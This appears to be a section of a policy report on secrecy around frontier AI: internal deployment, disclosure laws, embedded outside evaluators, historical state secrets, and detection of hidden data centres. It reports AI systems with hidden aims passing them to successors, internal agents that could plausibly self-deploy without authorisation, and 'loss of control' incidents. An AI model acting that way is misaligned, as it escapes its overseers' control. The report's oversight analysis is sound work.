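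Even the published results were hard to assess. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that mathematicians had already complained in September about claims without proofs. An independent advisory group had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results, but OpenAI only partly followed this advice. On October 7 it withdrew three manuscripts after somebody found a sign error, and it revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had versions that a computer could check. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims that one agent solved a problem in one attempt as "unverified" until people could use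 the model themselves.

Outsiders could check the proof itself, but not how the model found it, how much help it had or what else it could do. Mathematical results are unusually easy to disclose because a company can publish the answer without revealing the method. If an internal model were equally good at designing AI experiments, its owner would have strong reasons to keep the results secret.

Compute widens the gap further. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). At Astra's November price of $40 per million output tokens, that would cost about $5.2 million, more than five times the prize for solving the problem. This estimate is rough, because the work used a different model and the tokens may not all have been output. But an outsider who got the model the next day could not have repeated the result on an ordinary budget.

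### The argument over secrecy

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, is about internal deployment. It argues that the systems to which companies give the most sensitive work may be the ones that outside researchers understand least. Apollo describes two main dangers. A system with hidden aims could help to build its successors and pass those aims on without anyone outside being able to notice, or a small group could use an internal lead to gain power before anyone knew that it had one. Apollo's proposed remedies include safety policies that cover internal use, rules about which employees and systems get access, and some disclosure to governments. In 2025 Apollo acknowledged a "significant information gap" about what companies did. Since then, failures that tests had missed have appeared during internal use of the long-horizon model.

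Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, put the case more bluntly in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). If a company automates its research in secret, he argued, the few people who know about it must decide whether the system is safe while they are busy, competing with other companies and unable to ask most of the world's experts for help. The same people will also control the system, and outsiders will be unable to object to plans they don't know about. He therefore wants companies to tell the public what their best systems can do, what goals they are training those systems to have and why they think the systems are safe.

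The usual objection to openness is that it helps thieves and rivals. In the speedrun, one accidental disclosure put a useful training method into six rival entries, which gives the objection some support. The Navier–Stokes episode supports it more strongly. N+ reports that OpenAI began its project on September 1 after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and connected them to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI said that neither its agents nor its researchers had seen the two men's work before publication. If so, OpenAI set thousands of agents to work on the strength of a rumour that a solution existed. A company that announced a fourfold speed-up in AI research might provoke the same response.

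Secrecy also allows time to protect people. A model that is very good at breaking into computers would do harm if everyone had it before software companies had fixed the weaknesses it could find.

These objections are strong against publishing weights and fairly strong against publishing methods. They are weaker against publishing test scores, safety incidents or the bare fact that a more capable model exists, which is mostly what Kokotajlo asks for. Even so, the Navier–Stokes rumour shows that bare facts can do harm. Whether the harm from extra racing outweighs the benefit of extra scrutiny depends on how close the rivals already are. If they are three months behind and have spies or former colleagues at the company, keeping the public uninformed prevents a great deal of scrutiny while hiding little from the rivals.

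### What the law brings out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law that deals most directly with AI models companies use internally. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

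The public can't see the summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public-records law. A company must publish a full report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. The act defines catastrophic risk as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A model that makes its owner's research four times faster does not by itself meet that definition. A company could therefore obey the law without the public knowing the model's name or its effect on research.

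New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 it does not yet compel any disclosure of this kind. The final version closely follows California's law, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That office might ask questions that a quarterly summary would not answer, but what it learns need not become public. An internal project that advanced quickly without an incident would not trigger an incident report.

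The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, after which the law presumes that it carries systemic risk. But the act covers models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, also suggests that the duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product for others. It is unclear whether a model that designs next year's product is essential to it, so a company could argue that it is not and withhold information about the model's abilities from the Commission until release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes the same problem in regulation more widely, which leaves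 governments without the information that a public release would normally give them.

Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on them, but not disclosures to a newspaper, such as the insider's in *AI 2027*. Engineers who aren't responsible for safety risks are not covered either. European law allows public disclosure in some circumstances, chiefly when official channels have failed or danger is imminent, but most of the people who train frontier models work in America. An employee who only thinks the public should know how good the new model is, with no danger or offence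 to report, has little protection anywhere.

Lawsuits can reveal more. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number is an allegation that no court has yet tested. If it is even roughly right, the public did not know about most of those incidents when they happened.

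### Assessors inside the companies

An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal systems could find things that no law requires the company to publish. In an early trial in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves, though not ones robust enough to survive serious countermeasures. No company had the right to approve the report, but each could remove its own confidential information and could have withdrawn at any point without public disclosure. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Readers could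 be fairly confident in what the report contained, but could not tell whether a fifth company had joined and withdrawn.

For ordinary evaluations the terms could be tighter still. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol that June.

In September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised a better arrangement, in which embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to providing it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged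 material or the architecture of the models. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

Under the arrangement, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The public would not otherwise have had that figure, but it has to take METR's word for much of the reasoning because of the redactions.

OpenAI signed its agreements on November 16 with METR and three other organisations, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a good deal:

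- METR examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with access to its records and checkpoints. A second, broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope.
- Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could work covertly against their developers. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
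- Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's tests of finished models, and cannot publish its results about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought their access was nothing like an employee's. He pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. No assessor can read employees' internal messages about their work. OpenAI replied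 that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Some critics have their own quarrels with OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) appeared in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing the company, and Zvi also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still bargaining over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised access. The published terms support the complaint regardless of who makes it.

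More access would not solve everything. When METR and another organisation investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. An embedded team can also miss what it has no reason to look for. METR's access at OpenAI concerns one selected training run. If the company had another model that it did not want to discuss, it could leave that model out of the agreed scope without lying to METR, and rely on the people who trained it to say nothing.

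## How well have states kept decisive technologies secret in the past?

Governments have tried to keep decisive technologies secret before, and one project needed about half a million people to stay silent. Secrecy has worked better against the public than against rival states. The public mostly knows what officials announce and newspapers print, and rarely knows what to look for, while a rival state has spies, scientists who can guess what is possible and a strong reason to search. A programme can therefore stay out of the newspapers for years even though its main rival is reading its technical reports.

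### Five secrets compared

The dates in the table run from the start of serious work until the public could learn the main facts.

| Programme | People involved | What the state hid | Who found out first | How the secret ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project (United States, with Britain and Canada), 1942–1945 | 125,310 at the peak | Existence, purpose and method | Soviet intelligence, before the project formally began | The United States announced the bombing of Hiroshima |
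| Colossus computers (Britain), 1943–1975 | About 300 in the section that used them | Existence, and success against a German cipher | American allies, whom Britain told; no wartime enemy, as far as historians know | Britain released photographs in 1975 and a full technical report in 2000 |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ (Britain), 1970–1997 | Three inventors and a circle of colleagues | Existence and method | American academics, who invented it again from 1976 | GCHQ published its papers |
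| Stealth aircraft (United States), 1975–1988 | A small design team, later thousands of builders, pilots and ground crew | At first the whole project, later the aircraft's shape and performance | American aviation reporters | The Pentagon confirmed the technology in 1980 and released a photograph of the F-117 in 1988 |
| Biopreparat (Soviet Union), 1973–1992 | More than 30,000, by its former deputy head's estimate | Purpose and methods, behind a real civilian organisation | British and American intelligence, from a defector in 1989 | President Yeltsin admitted that the weapons programme had existed |

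The engineer Tommy Flowers designed Colossus for Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, to attack the German high command's teleprinter cipher. The first machine began work in early 1944, and there were ten by the end of the war. Britain then broke up most of them, and Flowers burned his plans on orders. Britain kept Colossus secret for three decades, but this didn't give it a thirty-year lead in computing. The American computer ENIAC became public in February 1946, and Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, was soon leading a computing laboratory at Manchester. He and his former colleagues could use what they had learned as long as they didn't reveal the source.

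The theory behind stealth aircraft was never secret. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published equations in 1962 for how radio waves scatter from edges, and the US Air Force translated his work in 1971. An engineer at the aircraft company Lockheed realised he could use the equations to calculate how an aeroplane made of flat panels would appear on radar. Lockheed flew a prototype in 1977. In August 1980, after reporters had learned part of the story, the defense secretary, Harold Brown, confirmed that the technology existed. The aircraft's shape stayed secret for longer. The F-117 entered service in 1983 at a remote base in Nevada, where it flew mostly at night, and in 1986 a toy company sold a popular model of the "F-19 stealth fighter" that looked nothing like the F-117.

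The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation it founded in 1973, a year after signing the treaty that bans such weapons. Biopreparat also made real vaccines and drugs, which explained why it needed fermenters and microbiologists. When anthrax escaped from an army plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. They then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and for more than two years neither side told its own public. The staff estimate comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, who defected in 1992 and described the work in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). Selling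 the book gave him a reason to exaggerate, but later historians have confirmed that the programme was very large.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project was little more than a set of paper studies in late 1942, and it reached its peak workforce 22 months later. Turnover was so high that the peak figure understates how many people were involved. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, using the official personnel history, that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, or about one American in 250. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month, and they took home stories about a vast plant in the desert.

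Most Manhattan Project workers had little to give away because they did not know what their plant was for. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* on why people joined the project quotes Bill Wilcox, who worked at the Oak Ridge uranium site in Tennessee. When he asked at his job interview what he would be working on, he was told only that it was secret. The army divided the work into compartments, so that each group learned what it needed for its own task, and hid the cost in other budgets.

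Information about the wartime atomic bomb project still leaked often. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a declassified official history in which security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching people who had no right to it, and about 100 of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The secret survived many leaks of this kind because hardly anyone who heard one could tell that it mattered. The congregations, for example, had no way to connect the sermons with a factory in Tennessee.

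Britain and the United States failed to hide their interest in an atomic bomb from the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Energy Department, Moscow first heard of British and American talk about a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the project. Harry Truman did not get a full briefing until April 1945, after he had become president. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. Censoring the papers hid their contents but showed someone who knew the field that a government thought the subject important.

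German and Japanese intelligence picked up only rumours. The Soviet Union did better, mainly because some of the project's scientists wanted to help it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, worked in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, was 19 when he volunteered to spy. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on what he saw through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. The three men were at Los Alamos at the same time, but none knew that the others were spying. Compartmentalisation could do little to stop them because their own work gave them access to what Moscow wanted. Los Alamos was also less compartmentalised than the rest of the project because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists needed to discuss one another's problems.

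*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what this history might mean for AI, gives other reasons for the failure. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of finding spies and disliked each other. The project also needed the best physicists, many of whom had left-wing sympathies. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried a good deal that Congress might cut off his funding or investigate him after the war. According to the essay, his security system worked against the Axis powers and American politicians, but not against the Soviet Union.

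Spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's workforce and sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium bomb. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. The Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore, because the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the good ore, and separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slow and expensive. Plutonium was easier for it to produce but needed a much more difficult design, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. Moscow received that design from two separate spies, so it could check one version against the other. The stolen design therefore undid part of what the Western allies had gained by controlling the ore.

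The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on August 29, 1949, was almost identical to the one the Americans had tested in 1945. Estimates of how much time spying saved are rough. OSTI's history gives a figure of at least 12 to 18 months. The historian David Holloway thought Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without stolen information by 1951 or 1952, 16 to 40 months later than they did. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because the scientists checked everything so laboriously, but he accepts that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. One essay argues that the new bomb was part of the reason Stalin agreed in 1950 to a North Korean invasion he had refused to support in 1948.

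The list of spies is still incomplete. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret papers at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who he was. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, describes a fourth Los Alamos spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, whom declassified records exposed only in 2019. Some writers have called him the most damaging of the four, but Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, conclude from the laboratory's documents that he probably was not.

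### What the Smyth Report disclosed

On August 6, 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Secretary of War Henry Stimson named the main sites and leading scientists in his *Stimson Press Release* (1945). On August 12, the War Department published a more detailed official history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth.

Groves had commissioned the Smyth Report partly because citizens of a democracy had a right to some account of what their government had done, but he also expected it to protect the remaining secrets. Tens of thousands of former employees were about to go home and talk, and the report established what they could discuss without risking prison. He also wanted it to name more scientists, because those who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit.

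In *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2012) compares the report's drafts with the published text. The published report explained the basic nuclear physics, who had run the project, why they had chosen Los Alamos, and critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs. It described the uranium bomb very vaguely and omitted the plutonium bomb's squeezing method, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. It gave two paragraphs to Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

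Groves judged each item by whether a scientist could build anything with it, but the outline was also useful to a government planning a whole industry. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve in separating uranium and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers new to the subject. They could also learn from it how much the Americans had spent and which approaches had succeeded. Gordin concludes that Groves's critics were more right than wrong. Spies then filled many of the gaps Groves had deliberately left, though neither he nor his critics knew this at the time.

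Scientists and contractors soon asked for more openness, and Groves appointed a committee under the chemist Richard Tolman to decide what the government could release. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* records that the committee doubted whether hiding scientific information could add to national security for long. By the end of 1946, reviewers had declassified about 500 documents.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

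GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had a much easier secret to keep because it had no factories or test explosions to hide and only a few people to watch.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Producing and delivering these keys had become a problem for the British armed forces. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he, like everyone else, assumed that sharing a key was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about protecting telephone calls. The person receiving a call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, which he could do because he knew what he had added. An eavesdropper could not separate the speech from the noise. The two people needed no shared key, because the recipient took part in the encryption.

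Ellis wondered in bed one night whether written messages could work in the same way, and proved within minutes that they could. In his January 1970 paper, he imagined three enormous look-up tables that anyone could own. The recipient chooses a secret number k, looks up the matching number x in the first table and sends x openly. The sender uses x and the second table to turn the message p into a coded text z. The recipient then uses z and k to look up p in the third table. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who knows x and z can't work out k or p.

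Nobody could build such tables, so Ellis needed a calculation to replace them, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large primes, keeps them secret and sends out the product, N. The sender raises the message M to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. With the primes 3 and 5, N is 15. If the message is 2, the sender divides 2¹⁵ by 15 and gets the remainder 8. To decode it, the recipient needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 15 and divided by (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8. That number is 7, and dividing 8⁷ by 15 leaves 2, the original message. An eavesdropper would have to find the primes first. This is easy for 15, but nobody has published a way to do it on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

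Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, then found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. They agree on a number x and a large number q. One chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder of xᵃ after division by q, and the other does the same with a secret number b. Each raises the number received to the power of their own secret number and divides by q again, which leaves both with the remainder of xᵃᵇ as the key. An eavesdropper sees x, q and the two remainders they sent, but has no practical way to calculate the key from them.

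None of this stayed exclusive to GCHQ for long. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working at Stanford without knowing of GCHQ's papers, proposed public-key cryptography in 1976. In November of that year they published the same key exchange that Williamson had written up for GCHQ only that August. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the RSA method, which includes Cocks's method as a special case. GCHQ had the idea about six years before the public researchers, and the first practical method less than three and a half years before them.

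Secrecy could not stop this because academics outside the secret world had the same problem and the same mathematics. Computer networks were beginning to connect people who had never met and couldn't exchange keys by courier. The academics could solve this problem without a stolen document or a laboratory.

GCHQ would have been in a stronger position if it had used the method. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks said that the agency considered it seriously and decided, correctly for the time, that it was too expensive. At the end of 1977, Ellis still described it internally as something to consider for possible applications. Objecting to the American work, or claiming credit for it, would have meant revealing the secret. The Register reported that GCHQ kept quiet when RSA appeared, and later conceded that it would probably have acted differently if it had known how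 much money the algorithm would be worth.

The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* describes a campaign by the US National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart, to restrict civilian use of the encryption that grew out of Diffie's discovery. Export rules slowed its spread, but the United States relaxed most of them in 2000, by which time online shops and banks depended on strong encryption. Robert Hannigan (2016), then GCHQ's director, said in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech at MIT, that encryption had once been a strategic advantage for rival power blocs and had become essential to individual freedom and safety.

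The academics also went further than GCHQ. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Ellis's history describes nothing like them. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him only that "you did more with it than we did". In Times Higher Education's *Of riddles wrapped in Enigmas*, Diffie said the British had started earlier, finished later and discovered slightly different things.

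GCHQ put the first of its papers online on December 16, 1997, about three weeks after Ellis died. Its claim to have been the first to invent public-key cryptography rests on its own files, and *Going to War over Prime Numbers* accepted the claim only if the papers were "authentic and complete". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote soon afterwards in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believed them.

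### What made concealment easier

The atomic bomb's existence became public in 1945, but the United States kept its monopoly for four more years because a rival still had to build reactors and factories. GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret until 1997, although it had lost its monopoly in 1976, when researchers outside government published the same idea. Keeping a monopoly therefore depends less on hiding a technology's existence than on how much a rival has to build and whether anyone else is working on the same problem.

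A small team makes a secret easier to keep, since there are fewer people for a spy to recruit or overhear, and fewer who might leak out of resentment. But secrecy depends more on how many people understand the whole project than on how many work on it. Hundreds of thousands of construction workers did less damage to the Manhattan Project's secrecy than a few people at Los Alamos. Dividing a project into compartments reduces the number who understand it, but also hinders the research, because people can't correct mistakes they don't know about or borrow solutions from other teams.

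Visible infrastructure is harder to hide. The Manhattan Project had a plant and workforce comparable in size to the American car industry, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Wartime censorship helped keep this out of the press, and there were no satellites to photograph the sites. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's sites, but a photograph of a drug factory doesn't show what is in its fermenters. Soviet journalists could not investigate the programme, and few of its employees could leave the country. Western intelligence had also long been at a disadvantage in the Soviet Union. During the Second World War, neither the British nor the American secret service had an agent in Moscow.

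A parallel civilian field can hide what a secret programme is for, but it also makes the programme less likely to stay ahead. Biopreparat needed that cover, since a country without a drug industry would have found it hard to explain the equipment. Civilian work ended GCHQ's lead, and it would have ended any lead that Britain got from Colossus. AI has a very large civilian field, so a secret programme could easily explain its purchases but would have trouble keeping its ideas to itself.

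### Secrets that nobody has found

All five secrets in the table came out, because a secret that never came out could not be listed. Suppose a government ran twenty secret programmes, of which ten leaked within five years and ten never leaked. A historian would know about only the ten that leaked, and might conclude that governments can't keep a secret for more than five years, even though half of the programmes stayed secret indefinitely.

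The missing cases probably include a disproportionate share of useful secrets. Ellis explains that agencies normally let cryptographers reveal their secrets only once it is clear that further secrecy would bring no benefit. If GCHQ had decided in 1997 that its papers were still worth keeping secret, historians would credit public-key cryptography to the Americans alone and would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

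A list of famous cases also has some bias in the other direction, towards secrets that lasted, because a programme that a newspaper exposes in its first month rarely becomes famous as a secret. "No known leak" may only mean that nobody has found the spy, as with Seborer for 74 years.

The effects of a decisive technology do not always give it away. Allied commanders read German messages throughout much of the Second World War, and for almost thirty years most historians explained the Allied victories without knowing this. A government can disguise an advantage in information as luck, good judgement or ordinary spying, but it would find it much harder to disguise sudden economic growth or a new weapon used in public.

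The fairest sample of state secrets would come from archives that opened all at once after a government collapsed, because they would include secrets that nobody had exposed. The fall of the Soviet Union nearly provided such a sample, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into the army's main biological laboratories.

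## Could a military build such a system in secret today?

The United States or China could probably train a capable AI model in secret today, but either would struggle to train the best one. A frontier model needs chips, electricity, buildings, data, algorithms and skilled people, and outsiders have some chance of noticing each. The amount of hardware matters most. A state might hide enough to match a leading model of early 2025, but AI companies have since built data centres many times larger.

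### The size of a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates how much compute such a project could gather. It assumes that the US government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips, and spend about as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Apollo's peak share, 0.8%, would now be about $244 billion a year. The paper does not specify how secret the project would be.

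Berg and Ho estimated the size of the training run in two ways. First, they assumed three years of spending at the Apollo programme's rate, with four-fifths of the money going on hardware and chips giving 30% better value each year. That would pay for a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days. Second, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales and assumed that most of the chips in the country were pooled. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run they knew of in mid-2025 and 10,000 times GPT-4's.

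Berg and Ho expected these chips to draw 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City uses on average, and thought that new gas plants due in 2027 could supply it. That figure looks low, because it allows about 270 watts for each H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 uses about 1,400 watts, including its share of the server and 10% for cooling. Part of the difference comes from their assumption that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. They also seem to scale the power down because chips usually run at about 40% of their top speed, but a chip waiting for data still uses a good deal of electricity. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18.5 GW.

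Even 7.4 GW, of which the computers would take about 6.7 GW, is far more than any existing site can supply. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1.04 GW for its computers. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 0.95 GW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 0.82 GW. The national project's computers would need 2.4 times as much power as those at all three sites together. Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch tracks, should reach about 2.26 GW in 2028.

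No government could hide the existence of a project that size. It would cost more than twice the roughly $100 billion a year that the United States declares for all its intelligence work. A government could at most hide the project's purpose, perhaps by presenting it as several ordinary commercial data centres.

A smaller secret project is more plausible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts (MW) of power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. A large state could fund that from a secret budget. But Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

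The leaders are also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual time for a very large data centre at one to three years. If the trend continued, a military that spent two years copying today's largest site would finish with about an eleventh of the capacity of the largest site at that time.

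### Chips, knowledge and people

Neither country could make frontier chips in a hidden factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A secret programme would have to get its chips from these suppliers, from a weaker domestic one, or from somebody who already had them.

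The American military could order chips through a contractor, or use some that a cloud company already owned. The Chinese military could use Huawei's chips, but fewer would be available. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Smuggling is another source of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, smugglers probably took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite US efforts to keep them out. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI compute. Researchers could still estimate the total from outside, though they couldn't say where each chip went.

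Data and algorithms are much easier to hide. A government can copy the public internet as companies do, add its own files, and store everything in an ordinary building. It can also read published research and study open-weight models. But the most valuable training methods are often company secrets, and a military without them would have to rediscover them, steal them or hire people who knew them.

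Hiring would create some risk of exposure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors that developers named for well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many builders, technicians and suppliers' staff. A rival could watch for well-known researchers who left their jobs and stopped publishing, as Flerov noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had stopped appearing. But a lack of publications is weaker evidence now, because many company researchers already publish little about their best work.

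### What outsiders could see

Epoch AI finds data centres through news, company announcements, social media and its own earlier research. It then examines satellite images and permits, according to its *Methodology*. Cooling equipment is often the most useful thing in the images, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signs become less visible as a site gets smaller. The table combines their descriptions with the amount of training each site could do, scaled down from Berg and Ho's 27 million chips. Berg and Ho put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that of xAI's Grok 3, from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶.

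| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Operations in 100 days | What might give it away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²⁴ | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁵ | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁶ | Cooling towers too large for the building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10²⁷ | Much more cooling equipment and a heavy power supply |

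A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW in a test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They say the 10,000 figure depends on a single piece of public research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

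A hidden site near the top of this range could train a model with more than twice the compute used to train Grok 3. The site would be a serious military asset, but far less powerful than the companies' best sites.

Electricity records could help reveal a secret data centre, because it would draw a large, steady supply day and night. Cryptocurrency mines use power in the same way, though. The US government has identified 137 of them in the country, some as large as 500 MW, and any of them would make good cover. An investigator would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a foreign government would rarely get.

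Sales records cover chips wherever they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's data to an owner. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. This figure is a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since the missing chips probably belong to many owners. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show what they are used for.

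Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check that states are keeping an agreement about AI. Chips could record their own work, devices could tap the traffic between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could put a data centre underground or underwater.

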